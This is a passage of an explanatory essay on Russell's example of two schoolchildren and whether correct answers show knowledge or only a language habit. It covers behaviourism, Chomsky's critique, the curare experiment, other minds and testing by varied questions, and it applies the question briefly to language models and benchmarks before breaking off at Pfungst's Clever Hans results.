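# Whether correct verbal answers show knowledge or only a language habit

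## Russell's example of the two schoolchildren

A pupil who answers a question correctly normally gets credit for knowing the answer. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about whether a correct answer shows that the pupil knows something or only that the pupil has learned to produce those words when asked. The dispute belongs to the philosophy of mind and the theory of knowledge, and it extends to patients, animals and machines whenever people judge what they know by what they say or do.

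In *The Analysis of Mind* (1921), the British philosopher Bertrand Russell describes two schoolchildren who are asked what six times nine is. One says fifty-four, the other fifty-six, and people say that the first child knows the answer and the second does not. Yet all that anyone can observe is that the first child has acquired the habit of saying "six times nine is fifty-four" and the second has not. This is a language habit, a learned disposition to produce certain words in response to certain words or situations. On this account, examinations are experiments for detecting such habits. The examiner has no interest in any thoughts the candidate may have, and no reason to suppose that even the best candidate thinks at all.

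Russell was expounding behaviourism here, not stating his own position. Behaviourism is the view that psychology should study, or that minds consist in, observable behaviour and dispositions to it. Russell attributed the conclusion to its leading advocate, the American psychologist John B. Watson, with the words "so Watson argues", and called the illustration "too crude for the authors in question". He thought the behaviourists somewhat overstated their case, but that it contained an important element of truth, which was that what people discover by looking into their own minds does not seem to differ fundamentally from what they discover by looking outward. This claim about introspection is much weaker than the claim that a successful pupil need not think.

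Russell had his own reason for taking the behaviourists seriously. His lecture attacks a theory he had held until shortly before, that consciousness is the essence of everything mental. The Austrian psychologist Franz Brentano had maintained in 1874 that every mental phenomenon is directed at an object. If Brentano was right, a child who knows what six times nine is must be in a state that is about the numbers, and no set of verbal habits would amount to that state. The behaviourists were trying to describe knowledge without this relation to an object, which made them useful allies, though not his only ones. Russell disagreed with them about mental images, which he insisted people have and which Watson wanted to expel from psychology. The psychologist M. Jackson Marr (2013), in *It Is Not Elementary, My Dear Watson*, recounts that when Watson reviewed Russell's book in 1922, he admitted to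 Russell that he would have to give ground about images.

### Watson and the language habit

Watson (1913), in *Psychology as the Behaviorist Views It*, had declared psychology a branch of natural science whose goal is to predict and control behaviour. He held that introspection was not an essential part of its methods, and he recognised no dividing line between human beings and other animals. The philosopher Gary Hatfield (2022), in *Russell and Behaviorism*, quotes Watson's 1914 textbook, in which Watson proposed to do without words such as "consciousness" and "imagery" and to work with stimulus, response and habit formation.

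Thought was the obvious obstacle to this programme, and Watson dealt with it by treating practically all thinking as silent speech, made up of small movements in the larynx. The language habit mattered so much to him because, if thinking is a kind of talking, explaining talk as habit also explains thought. Russell joked that a reader who expects a chapter on thought processes in a behaviourist's book finds one on "The Language Habit" instead, and he found it humiliating how "terribly adequate" the hypothesis turned out to be. By 1919 Watson was distinguishing explicit language habits, which other people can hear or see, from implicit ones, which are silent. *Do We Think in Words?* (Otis, 1920) attacks passages in which Watson supposed that a man sitting motionless at his desk may be using his muscles, those of the tongue and throat, as much as if he were playing tennis.

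Watson meant more by "habit" than parroting. In *Is Thinking Merely the Action of Language Mechanisms?*, Watson (1920) said he was startled that critics took the word to mean a fixed chain of responses. He used it for nearly everything in a person's make-up that is not inherited, and he held that a new problem calls for a recombination of old habits. He also sorted thinking into three grades. The lowest is running through word sequences that never vary, such as nursery rhymes, quotations and "2 and 2 equal 4". In the middle grade, a person searches for a half-forgotten stanza or tries one mathematical formula after another. The highest is working out a problem that is new to the person, such as what to do after suddenly losing a job and a fortune. Six times nine clearly belongs in the lowest grade for a child who has learned the table. Watson conceded that few of his colleagues would call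 the first two grades thinking at all, so Russell's example is the kind of case that suits behaviourism best.

Watson had less evidence for the highest grade. He asked a visiting colleague to think aloud about an odd curved pan on a stand near a sink. The man guessed that it was an invalid's table, then a failed invention, then something for washing or weighing a baby. Only on the third morning did he work out that a hairdresser rested her customers' necks in it. Watson compared the false starts to those of a rat in a maze, and inferred that silent thinking proceeds in the same way. His physical evidence came from unpublished recordings of tongue movements by his colleague Karl Lashley. When a subject whispered a sentence and then merely thought it, the two curves had similar shapes but different sizes. When the subject did other work in between, the resemblance disappeared. Watson replied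 that people can say the same word with many different combinations of muscles. That may be true, but he could use the same reply to reconcile his theory with almost any recording.

Otis, one of his opponents, argued that people fold maps and plan chess moves in images, without needing words. But he conceded more on simple sums. He allowed that someone who has learned to associate the symbols 7 and 8 with 15 can add them using symbols alone, provided the idea of adding is also in mind. If the idea of subtracting is in mind instead, the same two digits call up a different answer.

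### Why Russell compared the child to a horse

Behaviourism grew out of the study of animals. People say that a dog knows its name because it comes when they call. They observe only that the dog comes, and Russell called the claim that it knows anything an inference and a doubtful one. A bird building its first nest can hardly foresee the eggs. Careful observers therefore learned to describe what animals do without assuming consciousness, and the behaviourists applied the same method to people. Edward Thorndike, an American pioneer of experiments on animal learning, had already taken a step in that direction in 1911, when, according to Hatfield, he wrote that a scientist may study a man's thinking of 9 × 7 and the colour of his hair with substantially the same attitude and methods.

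The horse in Russell's example turns into its usual stable, and nobody needs to suppose that it has thought about where it lives. On the behaviourist's account, the child who answers "fifty-four" differs from the horse only in having more numerous and complicated habits. An observer who doesn't credit the horse with thought because of its regular behaviour has no better reason to credit the child, although one could also use the comparison to argue for crediting both.

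### The pupil in Russell's later books

Russell soon moved some distance in that other direction. In *Philosophy* (published in Britain as *An Outline of Philosophy*), Russell (1927) replaced the horse with a rat. He saw no important difference between the rat that has learned a maze and "knows" the way out and the boy who has learned certain verbal reactions and "knows" the multiplication table. In 1921 he had used the comparison with an animal to deny thought to the child, but now he used it to extend the word "know", until even a thermometer could be said, in a thin sense, to know the temperature. He treated language as a bodily habit that people learn as they learn football or bicycling, and he counted the theory of language among the strongest points in behaviourism's favour.

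The same book also contains several cases that strain the view. Russell wrote that when people say a reader knows that Columbus crossed the ocean in 1492, they primarily mean that writing it down is the way to pass examinations, which is as useful to the reader as getting out of the maze is to the rat. But he added that they mean something more, since historians have rules for weighing documents, and that there is something right in the plain reply that Columbus really did cross. In another chapter, he described telling his son, then not quite three, that a three-cornered piece of bread and butter was a triangle. The next day the boy pointed, unprompted, to triangular pieces in the pavement of the Albert Memorial and named them correctly. Russell thought this was enough to satisfy an examiner that a child knows what a triangle is. He considered the verbal definition far easier, and thought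 one might with patience teach it to a parrot. Two verbal habits can therefore differ greatly as evidence, since the boy applied the word to triangles of different colour, size and material, while the parrot would need only a cue to recite the definition.

Russell's strongest reservation about behaviourism in 1927 drew on the work of the German psychologist Wolfgang Köhler, who had set problems for chimpanzees on Tenerife. One of them, Sultan, had two bamboo sticks that were each too short to reach a banana. He fitted one into the other and then went straight to the fruit. Köhler called this insight, by which he meant a complete solution carried out smoothly, without the fumbling of trial and error. Russell noticed that Sultan seemed to have first joined the sticks more or less by accident, but he still took the phenomenon seriously. He also saw it in the schoolboy who struggles with algebra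 for a time and then one day knows what it is all about. He wrote that the behaviourists' thesis could not be called proved until they could explain such discoveries.

By 1959 Russell was describing behaviourism as a method he had wanted to push as far as it would go but had never been inclined to accept as a philosophy. In *My Philosophical Development* he returned to the sum and compared it with an experiment by the Russian physiologist Ivan Pavlov. Pavlov taught a dog to choose a door marked with a circle over one marked with an ellipse, then gradually made the ellipse rounder until the dog could no longer tell them apart and broke down. Russell wrote that much the same happens to schoolboys who are asked for six times nine or seven times eight. They soon learn, he said, that the answer is either fifty-four or fifty-six, but may take a long time to learn which is which.

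This detail improves the 1921 example. Fifty-six is the right answer to seven times eight, so the second child very probably has a language habit too, triggered here by a similar question. Unlike the second child, the first distinguishes between the two questions, and Russell's own test of knowledge, in Lecture XIII of the 1921 book, depends on what happens when the question varies.

Russell also compared people with machines in the 1959 book. If someone says "dog" on seeing a dog and "cat" on seeing a cat, other people take that as evidence that he knows the difference. Russell observed that an engineer could build a machine to do the same, but that anyone who said the machine knew something would seem to be speaking metaphorically. He argued that things happen in people that do not happen in machines. For example, a machine could groan and complain of toothache without feeling anything.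 The example is persuasive about pain but less so about knowledge, because telling dogs from cats does not obviously require any feeling.

### Knowing, believing, understanding and thinking

These examples blur two senses of "know". Knowing that something is so means grasping a fact, such as that six nines are fifty-four. Knowing how to do something is an ability, such as swimming or reciting the nine times table. A person can have one without the other. Russell once sat on a London bus next to a former consul who was visiting the city for the first time. The man knew that the Foreign Office was in Downing Street but did not recognise it when they passed it. He could have sent a letter there, but he could not have walked there. Similarly, a child who says "fifty-four" may know that six nines are fifty-four, or may only know how to continue a familiar chant.

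To believe something is to take it to be true, rightly or wrongly. The child who says fifty-six may sincerely believe it, while the child who says fifty-four may be guessing. Understanding requires more than one correct belief. It means grasping how the parts of a subject are related, and people show it by applying, explaining and extending an answer. A child who understands six times nine can lay out six rows of nine counters, or add nine to fifty-four to find seven times nine.

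Thinking happens at a particular time, whereas knowing is a lasting condition. A person still knows the multiplication table while asleep. Watson used "thinking" for any silent run of words, including a remembered limerick, but most people use it only for working something out. Being conscious differs from both thinking and knowing. Russell listed perceiving, remembering, having ideas and believing as ways of being conscious of something, and a toothache is the clearest example of a state that a person feels. At any given moment, people are not conscious of most of what they know, so an examiner who cannot tell whether a pupil is thinking, or is conscious of anything, has not yet shown that the pupil lacks knowledge.

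### Why the example now applies to language models

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, that engineers first train to predict the next piece of text. The network takes a stretch of writing and assigns a probability to each possible next piece. Engineers use a procedure that shifts the numbers slightly, so that the piece that really came next would have received a higher probability, and repeat this on more text. They usually go on to train the network to answer questions and carry out tasks. If the training text contained multiplication tables, the network will tend to follow "six times nine is" with "fifty-four", which closely fits the definition of a language habit. Developers also test their models much as schools test children, using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions for scoring and comparing AI systems. Russell's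 readers could assume that the pupils he described as bundles of verbal habits had minds, but nobody can take that for granted with a language model. A high benchmark score does not settle whether the system knows its answers, understands them or has only the habit of giving them.

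## The argument that examiners observe only habits of word use

Russell's paragraph about the two schoolchildren runs several claims together, and a reader can accept some of them without accepting the rest. The argument has four premises:

1. People credit others with knowledge on the strength of how those others behave.
2. In an examination, the relevant behaviour is the use of words.
3. Habit explains this use of words.
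4. Nobody should infer more than the explanation of the behaviour requires.

If all four are true, the examiner has no reason to infer any thought in the candidate.

Russell states the first three more or less openly. He implies the rule against unnecessary inference when he compares the child with the horse. That rule lets an observer explain the child's answers without assuming that the child thinks, but it does not by itself justify concluding that the child does not think.

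### Three conclusions from the same premises

People have used the argument to conclude that examiners do not observe thoughts, that knowledge is only a habit of word use, and that thought does not exist. These conclusions need different amounts of support.

Premises 1 and 2 are enough to show that an examiner does not observe the candidate's thoughts. The examiner hears or reads words, and few people would claim that an examiner can inspect anything else in the candidate. But strictly speaking, the examiner doesn't observe a habit either. A habit is a disposition, which covers what the candidate would say next week or to a different teacher, and the examiner has heard one answer on one occasion. A candidate who remembers only that the answer is either fifty-four or fifty-six will be right half the time by guessing. Russell gave a case in 1927 with much better evidence. If someone tells a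 man that the telephone number he wants is 2467, and the man then calls that number, the odds against his doing so by chance are roughly 10,000 to 1. In both cases the observer has to infer something behind the behaviour, so a behaviourist who speaks of habits cannot object to such inferences in general.

The claim that knowledge is nothing but the habit needs premises 3 and 4 and an unlisted assumption that knowledge consists of whatever people use to detect it. Most things do not consist of the evidence used to detect them. Robinson Crusoe concluded from a footprint that someone else had been on his island, but the footprint was only evidence of the visitor. In 1921 Russell limited the claim to "knowing" in the sense in which people can ascertain what others know, which makes it safer but less interesting. By 1927 he was defending a similar view as a definition, in which knowing is a manner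 of reacting to the environment and not a state of mind that only the knower can observe. He thought this approach more fruitful than the traditional one. A definition of this kind should be judged by whether it sorts cases sensibly, and the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle later argued that mere habits are the wrong sort of disposition to count as intelligence. Someone who accepts Russell's definition can still believe in thoughts, but would not use the word "knowledge" to refer to them.

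To conclude that there is no thought, a behaviourist needs all four premises and a fifth, that an examination would have revealed any thought the candidate had. Failing to observe something is good evidence of its absence only if the search would probably have found it. For example, a teacher can conclude that a classroom is empty after looking round it and seeing no children, but not after only listening at the door and hearing nothing, because the children may be reading.

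The rule for updating odds in probability theory makes the mistake exact. The odds that a child was thinking, after the examiner has heard the answer, equal the odds beforehand multiplied by a ratio:

(chance of "fifty-four" if the child was thinking) ÷ (chance of "fifty-four" if the child was not)

Suppose that habit alone would produce the correct answer just as reliably as habit accompanied by thought. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and the answer does not change the odds that the child thought about the sum. An examiner who already believed that nine-year-olds usually think about their sums has been given no reason to doubt it, because the behaviourist has shown only that the answer is not evidence for thought.

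In 1921 Russell said that behaviourists do not deny that all sorts of things may go on in people's minds, but hold only that science cannot observe them. By 1927 he was attributing the stronger view to Watson, whose position he divided into five propositions: (1) the most certain facts are public ones, which several observers can confirm; (2) physical science can account for everything that outside observers can see people do; (3) nothing suggests that people can learn facts about human beings by any other route; (4) introspection, as a special means of discovery, is a superstition; and (5) there is no reason to believe in "thought" as opposed to speech and other bodily behaviour. Russell was inclined to grant the first three and rejected the last two, which he thought behaviourists wrongly took to follow from the others.

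Russell objected that public facts also rest on private observations. If twelve people watch a screen and all say "now" when a light flashes, physics implies that each has received a separate stimulus. The flash counts as a public fact because their reactions agree. People can agree in the same way about the smell of asafoetida, a foul-smelling resin, although each person notices its unpleasantness privately. Russell concluded that there is no reason to deny the reality of thought, and he counted dreams as thought for this purpose. His reply works well for smells and dreams, but an examiner cannot use it to determine whether anything similar happens in a child who says "fifty-four".

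### Whether habit explains what people say

The American behaviourist B. F. Skinner made the most detailed attempt to defend premise 3. In *Verbal Behavior* (1957), he tried to explain speech with concepts from his experiments on rats and pigeons. In a typical experiment, a rat in a box presses a bar, receives a pellet of food, and then presses the bar more often. The pellet is a reinforcer, an event that strengthens the behaviour it follows. If pellets come only when a light is flashing, the rat learns to press only then, and the light is the stimulus for its response. Skinner measured the strength of the response by how fast the rat kept pressing after the pellets stopped.

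In *A Review of B. F. Skinner's Verbal Behavior*, the linguist Noam Chomsky (1959) accepted that Skinner's terms have a reasonably clear meaning in experiments on rats. He argued that, when applied to speech, they cover almost nothing people say if taken literally and are no more scientific than the everyday words they replace if taken metaphorically.

One of Chomsky's examples is a person who looks at a painting and says "Dutch". Skinner held that subtle properties of the painting control this response. But the same person might have said that the painting clashed with the wallpaper, that it was hanging too low, or something about last summer's camping trip. Skinner could explain each remark only by naming a different property of the painting as the controlling one. The listener can then identify the stimulus only after hearing the response, so the theory predicts nothing. Chomsky also pointed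 out that he had often used the words "Eisenhower" and "Moscow" without ever being stimulated by the man or the city.

Chomsky found the same problem with reinforcement. Skinner allowed that the readers a writer may have centuries later can reinforce the writing. Chomsky argued that, in this usage, saying something reinforces a person amounts to saying that the person wants, likes or hopes for it.

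Chomsky directed these criticisms at "stimulus", "response" and "reinforcement", but they also apply to "habit", which can also be used strictly or loosely. In the strict sense, a habit is a particular response that training has attached to a particular cue. This describes a child who has chanted the nine times table every morning for a year, but not one who has learned long multiplication and works out that 47 × 86 is 4,042, since that child has probably never met the sum and cannot have practised the answer. One can say that the second child has a habit of multiplying correctly, but in this loose sense "habit" is just another name for the ability to multiply and does not explain how the child does it.

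Russell had noticed this difficulty in 1927. He accepted that children's first sentences repeat what they have heard and raise no problem that single words do not. When his daughter was eighteen months old, he overheard her saying that last year she used to dive off the diving-board, and he was sure that she was repeating "last year" without understanding it. But he thought that "a new principle" comes in when a child combines known words into a sentence that the child has never heard and that correctly expresses what the child wants to say. The child must respond to the arrangement of the words as well as the words themselves, because "cats eat mice" and "mice eat cats" contain the same words but mean different things. Russell tentatively doubted that association could explain this sensitivity to form.

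Behaviourists can reply, as Watson had already said, that a new problem calls for a recombination of old habits. Long multiplication does consist of small drilled steps, such as six sevens and carrying the four. Skinner, for his part, described his book as an interpretation of everyday facts, not an experiment, much as a geologist explains a mountain range by processes that other people have measured in a laboratory. Extrapolation of this kind is fair in general, but a geologist can say what pressure and temperature mean in the mountain, while Chomsky's complaint was that Skinner could not say what the stimulus was until the person had spoken. The appeal to recombination leaves a similar gap, because behaviourists must still explain what selects the right habits for a new sum and puts them in the right order.

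Premise 3 is therefore quite plausible for six times nine, but it becomes less plausible as the questions become less familiar. A behaviourist who generalises from the times table to a whole examination is relying on the case that most favours the premise.

Even so, Chomsky's criticism does not show that the child thinks. He wrote that predicting the behaviour of a complex organism or machine would naturally require knowing its internal structure and how it processes information. But most organs of the body have a complicated internal structure and are not conscious.

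The review also contains evidence that learning can take place before any performance reveals it. In an experiment by the psychologist Hugh Blodgett, rats explored a maze without any reward. When food was introduced, their errors fell markedly compared with those of rats that had not explored it. They had apparently already learned the layout, but anyone who had tested them earlier by how directly they ran to the end would have concluded that they had not. A behaviourist could reasonably say that the rats already had the right disposition and lacked only an occasion to show it, but this puts the knowledge in something the observer had not yet seen.

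### Silent speech and the curare experiment

Watson's theory of silent speech has a testable consequence. If "practically all natural thought" goes on in the larynx, as Watson claimed in 1913 (quoted by Hatfield), a person whose speech muscles cannot move should think much less well, or not at all.

An American anaesthetist, Scott Smith, carried out something close to this test in 1946 for a different reason. Anaesthetists had begun to use curare, a plant poison that causes paralysis by preventing nerve signals from making muscles contract. According to the notes for *The Man Who Purposefully Paralyzed Himself*, an episode of the medical podcast The Curious Clinicians, doctors disagreed about whether the drug also made people unconscious. Some believed it did, and operated on paralysed patients with only a local anaesthetic or none. Smith was uneasy about this and had his colleagues paralyse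 him while he was awake.

Smith's colleagues began to inject him with a purified extract of curare at 2.11 in the afternoon, while instruments recorded the electrical activity of his brain. Smith was to speak for as long as he could, then signal with whatever muscles still worked. By 2.20 he could no longer speak, but he could nod and twitch his fingers. When his colleagues asked, he signalled that he was awake and did not need a breathing tube. At 2.26, after a further dose, he could not breathe unaided or open his eyelids, but he could still feel pain and signal correct answers. He gradually lost all voluntary movement. His colleagues inserted a breathing tube at 2.45 and began to reverse the paralysis six minutes later. By six o'clock he felt weak but otherwise almost normal.

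Smith and his colleagues published the results in 1947 as "The lack of cerebral effects of d-tubocurarine". According to The Curious Clinicians, Smith still remembered the panic and the feeling of drowning in an interview thirty years later. He recalled that the few seconds it took to insert the tube had seemed unusually long.

This is strong evidence against the theory that thinking consists of movements in the throat. One clear case is enough to refute a claim about all thinking. Watson had said "practically all", which allows for exceptions, but nothing suggests that Smith's thinking was one. He was an ordinary speaker who kept answering questions after he lost his voice. A defender of Watson could suppose that Smith's fingers had taken over from his tongue, or that his larynx kept moving too faintly to notice. The first suggestion is hard to maintain because his fingers also stopped moving,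 and the second is very difficult to test.

The only evidence about the last minutes of paralysis is what Smith said afterwards. Memories can be mistaken, and he presumably expected to stay awake. But behaviourists have no special reason to reject a late report. While confining himself to what an outside observer can discover, Russell accepted that children sometimes repeat a remark they had seemed not to hear, and that this shows they had perceived it.

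The experiment also does not settle whether people can think without words. Smith may have been talking to himself the whole time, since the brain could produce inner speech without moving any muscle. The experiment gives much better evidence that he was aware of his situation than that he could still reason well, because by the end nobody could get an answer from him.

When patients given only curare did not move or complain, some doctors concluded that they felt nothing. This was a mistake, because the drug would have prevented movement and complaint whether or not the patients felt anything.

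### The examiner's own mind

Premise 4 has an awkward consequence when the pupil applies it to the examiner. The pupil sees the examiner read "fifty-four" and make a tick. Long practice would explain the tick, so the pupil has no need to suppose that the examiner thinks. The same reasoning applies to the examiner's colleagues and to all behaviourist authors.

Russell expected people to object to this argument only when it was applied to themselves. He remarked that we are all willing to admit that other people are thoughtless, but we feel sure that we can perceive ourselves thinking. Watson answered that observing oneself is the same kind of activity as observing others and reveals no thought either. In 1927 Russell replied that Watson gives as much evidence of thinking as anyone does, so if Watson himself is not convinced, "we are all in a bad way".

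A behaviourist who makes an exception for himself has a different problem. He knows of at least one person whose correct answers sometimes come from thought. If he maintains that everyone else gives similar answers without thinking, he needs two explanations for what looks like one kind of behaviour, so his theory is hardly the more economical one. Premise 4 is sensible advice when people apply it to everything they know, but it misleads when they apply it to a single answer, because other facts about the speaker may make thought a better explanation than that answer alone would.

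Russell's positive account of other minds, in the opening chapter of the 1927 book, starts with an example in which he asks a policeman the way and hears "fourth turn to the right, third to the left". He takes it for granted that the policeman has a mind and means to give directions, as Russell would if he made those sounds himself. But a maker of waxworks could put a gramophone inside a lifelike figure and have it direct visitors to the best part of the exhibition. Russell believes that other people's remarks mean something chiefly because they are so like his own that they probably have similar causes. He admits that such analogies are not conclusive and often lead people astray.

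In *Human Knowledge* (1948), Russell made the analogy into a formal principle. He thought that people could learn from physics about the structure of the world in space and time, but nothing about what it is like in itself. Yet people are convinced that others have thoughts and feelings much like their own, and he thought this conviction needed a postulate that physics did not supply. He restated the postulate in 1959 in terms of two kinds of event, A and B. Suppose that, whenever both can be observed, there is reason to believe that A causes B. Then if someone observes B but cannot observe whether A occurred, A probably did. Likewise, if someone observes A but cannot observe whether B occurred, B probably did.

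An examiner can observe in her own case that working out 47 × 86 is what leads her to say "4,042". When a pupil says it, she can observe only the words, but the postulate makes it probable that the pupil has worked it out too. The postulate gives less support for thinking that a pupil who answers "fifty-four" to six times nine has worked it out. Like most adults, the examiner often gives that answer without any working she can notice, so she should expect the same of a well-drilled child.

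The encyclopedia article *Other Minds* describes two objections to this way of arguing. One could in principle check the conclusion of an ordinary argument from analogy directly, but nobody can look into another mind to check this one. The argument also implies that people learn what it is to have a thought or a pain from their own case alone, although they learn the words "thought" and "pain" from others, who apply them to what they can see a child doing. A further weakness is that each person generalises from a single case, which can disprove a general claim, as Smith's did, but gives rather poor support for one.

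In *My Philosophical Development*, Russell wrote that as a matter of pure logic he could have had all his experiences even if no other minds existed, and that analogy supplies only part of the reason for believing that they do. He still saw no reason to disagree with common sense on the point. These objections apply to adults as much as to children, so while they may trouble a philosopher who wants to know whether anyone else has a mind, they give an examiner no special reason to doubt the pupil.

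### Why the analogy is weaker for a machine

A child resembles the examiner in many ways besides the answer it gives. The child has the same kind of brain, learned to speak in much the same way, counts on its fingers, gets bored, and is pleased to be right. If these features are connected with thought in the examiner, they probably are in the child too.

A pocket calculator that displays "54" shares almost none of them. Russell's postulate also applies only where observation gives reason to believe that events of kind A cause events of kind B. Engineers can explain how a calculator produces its answer without mentioning thought, so the number has at least two known kinds of cause. Seeing it on a display is no reason to favour the kind that operates in people.

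Language models are a harder case, because their answers resemble human ones in far more ways. They can show their working, admit a mistake and explain why six nines are ten less than eight eights. But engineers trained them to predict what comes next in human writing, so a successful model would sound like a person whether or not it thought. The resemblance is therefore much weaker evidence of thought than it would be in a creature that had not learned from such examples. Similarly, the waxwork policeman's maker chose its words to be convincing.

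This weakens the argument that a machine thinks, but gives no reason to conclude that machines cannot think. Russell noted that nobody could yet combine a microscope, a thermometer and other instruments into a single device that reacted as a whole, but said that this perhaps showed only the limits of mechanical skill at the time. He thought the chief difference between instruments and living bodies was that living bodies learn by association. A chocolate machine will never dispense chocolate at the word "Abracadabra" alone, even if someone says it every time they insert a penny. Language models acquire associations in training, so this difference does not separate them from living things as it did the machines of 1927. If researchers found that a model reached its answers by steps like those people go through, the analogy between the model and people would rest on more than the wording of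 its answers.

### Knowing without conscious thinking

An examiner can stop looking for thought and still ask whether the pupil knows the answer. In 1927 Russell gave the example of a spectator at a race who calls out "they're off" at the right moment. Light travels from the runners to his eyes, a signal passes along the optic nerve, something happens in his brain that depends on his having learned English, and further signals move his throat and tongue. Russell called this nearly the simplest example of knowledge that anyone could give. The spectator is presumably conscious of the runners, but he does not deliberate or need to infer that they have started.

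The adult who says "fifty-four" at once is in a similar position. She knows the answer as well as anyone does, though she may have been thinking about something else when she gave it. It would be odd to deny her credit for knowing it because she did not consciously multiply. Smith, in his last minutes of paralysis, was conscious but could not have passed any examination. Some patients with brain injuries can still calculate after losing fluent language, which is another reason not to judge people's abilities by what they can say.

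Someone can therefore think consciously without being able to answer correctly, or answer correctly without conscious thought. An examination may provide good evidence that a candidate knows something while leaving open whether the candidate consciously thought about it. If a language model's answers are good evidence of knowledge, doubts about its consciousness do not weaken that evidence. However good the answers are, they do not show that the model is conscious.

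## Testing knowledge by varying the question

A single right answer may be a lucky guess, so a test of knowledge needs more than one question. In Lecture XIII of *The Analysis of Mind*, Russell provisionally treated a person as an instrument that responds to stimuli, and considered when an observer would say that the responses show knowledge. He concluded that they must be accurate, which depends on how they vary with the question, and that they must also suit the responder's own purpose.

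### Two boys and two weathercocks

Russell imagined asking a boy what twice two is. The boy says "four", and the questioner takes this as evidence that he knows. But the boy also says "four" when asked what twice three, twice four and twice five are, which makes it clear that he knows nothing about it. Russell compared him to a weathercock he knew that always pointed north-east. Anyone who first saw it on a cold March day would have thought it excellent, but would have begun to doubt it on the first warm day of spring.

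Russell then imagined a boy who also says "four" at first, but who is asked the same question every day at breakfast. On later mornings he says five, six, seven or any other number at random. He is like a weathercock that keeps spinning while the wind stays the same, and his first answer was right by luck.

Russell drew two conditions from these failures. An instrument is accurate when:

- (a) it responds differently to stimuli that differ in relevant ways;
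- (b) it responds alike to stimuli that do not.

The boy who always says "four" breaks condition (a), and the boy who answers at random breaks condition (b). An examiner needs to check both conditions, because a test of one can miss a failure of the other. For example, the daily question at breakfast would never expose the boy who always says "four", because he would be right every morning.

A pupil can be accurate in this sense and still be wrong. Suppose a pupil has swapped two entries in the table and always says fifty-six for six nines and fifty-four for seven eights. This pupil gives different answers to different questions and the same answer to the same question, so both conditions hold, but both answers are wrong. Russell saw this problem and used his condition about purpose to deal with it. In an ordinary examination, the examiner deals with it by checking the answers against a list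 of the right ones.

### Who decides which differences matter

Both conditions depend on the word "relevant". Russell said that what is relevant depends on the nature and purpose of the instrument. For a weathercock, the direction of the wind is relevant but its strength is not. For the boy, the meaning of the words is relevant, but not how loudly they are spoken or whether his father or his schoolmaster speaks them. Russell added that it would be relevant if the questioner were another boy of the same age, who should get a different reply.

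A weathercock has the purpose its maker gave it, but nobody made the boy to answer sums, so what is relevant must depend on the examiner's purpose. A doctor who tests the boy's hearing by asking him sums in a quieter and quieter voice cares much more about loudness than about whether he can multiply. The same answers could therefore be accurate for the doctor and inaccurate for the schoolmaster.

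This does not make knowledge of arithmetic a matter of opinion, because once an examiner has decided to test multiplication, the facts of multiplication determine which questions should get the same answer. "Six nines" and "three eighteens" have the same answer although they sound different, and "six and nine" has a different answer from "six nines" although the two sound alike. But the examiner has to know these facts already. Otherwise, if a pupil said "fifty-four" to both "six nines" and "three eighteens", the examiner could not tell whether the pupil was satisfying condition (b) or breaking condition (a).

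The effect of rewording is harder to judge in other subjects. Two historians, for example, may disagree about whether rewording a question about the causes of a war has turned it into a different question. Even in arithmetic, an examiner can overlook a difference that matters to the pupil. A boy who has been asked the same sum at breakfast for three months may well say "seven" because he is bored or thinks someone is teasing him, while the questioner believes that nothing relevant has changed since the first morning.

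### What a run of right answers rules out

Suppose a teacher thinks a pupil is equally likely to know a set of multiplication facts or to be guessing between two numbers for each one. A pupil who knows the facts will always answer correctly, and a pupil who is guessing will do so half the time. By Bayes' rule, one right answer doubles the odds that the pupil knows the facts, from even to 2 to 1, which is a probability of 2/3. Five independent right answers double the odds five times, to 32 to 1, which is a probability of about 97 per cent.

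The answers have to be independent for this to work. If the teacher asks for six nines five times, a pupil who guessed "fifty-four" the first time will probably remember saying it, so the four later answers will add almost no evidence. Asking for five different products is a much better test. The result also depends on the teacher's initial estimate. If the teacher expected only one such pupil in ten to know the products, the odds would start at 1 to 9, and five right answers would raise the probability to 32/41, or about 78 per cent.

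A pupil can also answer correctly from memory, without understanding. Suppose the teacher considers three cases equally likely: the pupil understands multiplication, has memorised the table without understanding it, or is guessing between two numbers. Five right answers reduce the probability of guessing from 1/3 to 1/65, but leave understanding and memorisation equally likely, at 32/65 each. A hundred more right answers would not show which of these is true, because a pupil who had memorised the table well would get those right too. That pupil may do better on the table than one who understands multiplication but works out each product slowly.

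### Discriminating questions

To tell understanding from drill, the teacher needs a discriminating question, one that a pupil with understanding would be expected to answer differently from a pupil with only the habit. For example, the teacher might ask how much more six nines are than five nines. A pupil who understands the products can see that the difference is one nine, but a pupil who has learned "six nines are fifty-four" only as a string of words has no memorised reply. The teacher might also ask how many chairs there are in six rows of nine, so that the pupil has to recognise a multiplication without hearing the word "times".

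Suppose that a pupil who understands gets such a question right nine times out of ten, and a pupil with only the habit gets it right two times out of ten. One right answer then multiplies the odds that the pupil understands by 0.9 ÷ 0.2, or 4.5, and two independent right answers multiply them by about 20. A hundred questions from the table could not do this, because both pupils would get them right. A question so hard that both would miss it is just as useless, because an answer is informative only when the pupils' chances of success differ.

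With the same figures, a wrong answer also counts as evidence, dividing the odds that the child understands by 8. But the teacher should check that the child knows what a row is before lowering the odds.

Both examples have weaknesses. A pupil who has memorised forty-five and fifty-four can subtract one from the other without seeing how the products are related, so a correct answer shows only some skill. The question about chairs contains the words "six" and "nine", so a pupil who says "fifty-four" whenever those numbers come up together will get it right. The teacher can check for this by asking how many chairs there are if a room has six and someone brings in nine more. A pupil who still says "fifty-four" was responding only to the numbers. This test applies Russell's condition (a), since the two questions share their numbers but differ in the relevant way.

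Practice can also stop a question from distinguishing knowledge from a language habit. If a class spends a week on problems about chairs in rows, the pupils can acquire a language habit for those too. An examiner who does not know what the pupils have practised therefore cannot be sure that a question distinguishes the two.

### The horse that watched the questioner

A pupil can also pick up information from the examiner. In the early twentieth century, a horse in Berlin known as Clever Hans appeared to read, count, do sums and name the day of the week for any date, tapping out his answers with a hoof. According to the magazine Skeptical Inquirer (2013), he became world-famous, and a scientific commission, faced with a heated dispute between believers and sceptics, assigned the psychologist Oskar Pfungst to run experiments.

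In *Clever Hans* (1907 in German, 1911 in English), Pfungst describes giving the horse Hans the same kinds of problem under two conditions. The questioner knew the answer in tests "with knowledge", while nobody present knew it in tests "without knowledge". For example, an experimenter would hold up a numbered card so that only Hans could see the number. For the sums, Hans's owner, Mr von Osten, whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another. Neither man knew the other's number, so only Hans could have known the total.

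| Task | Correct when the questioner knew the answer | Correct when the questioner did not |
|---|---|---|
| Tapping the number on a card | 98% of 42 tests | 8% of 49 tests |
| Finding a given word in a row of placards | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
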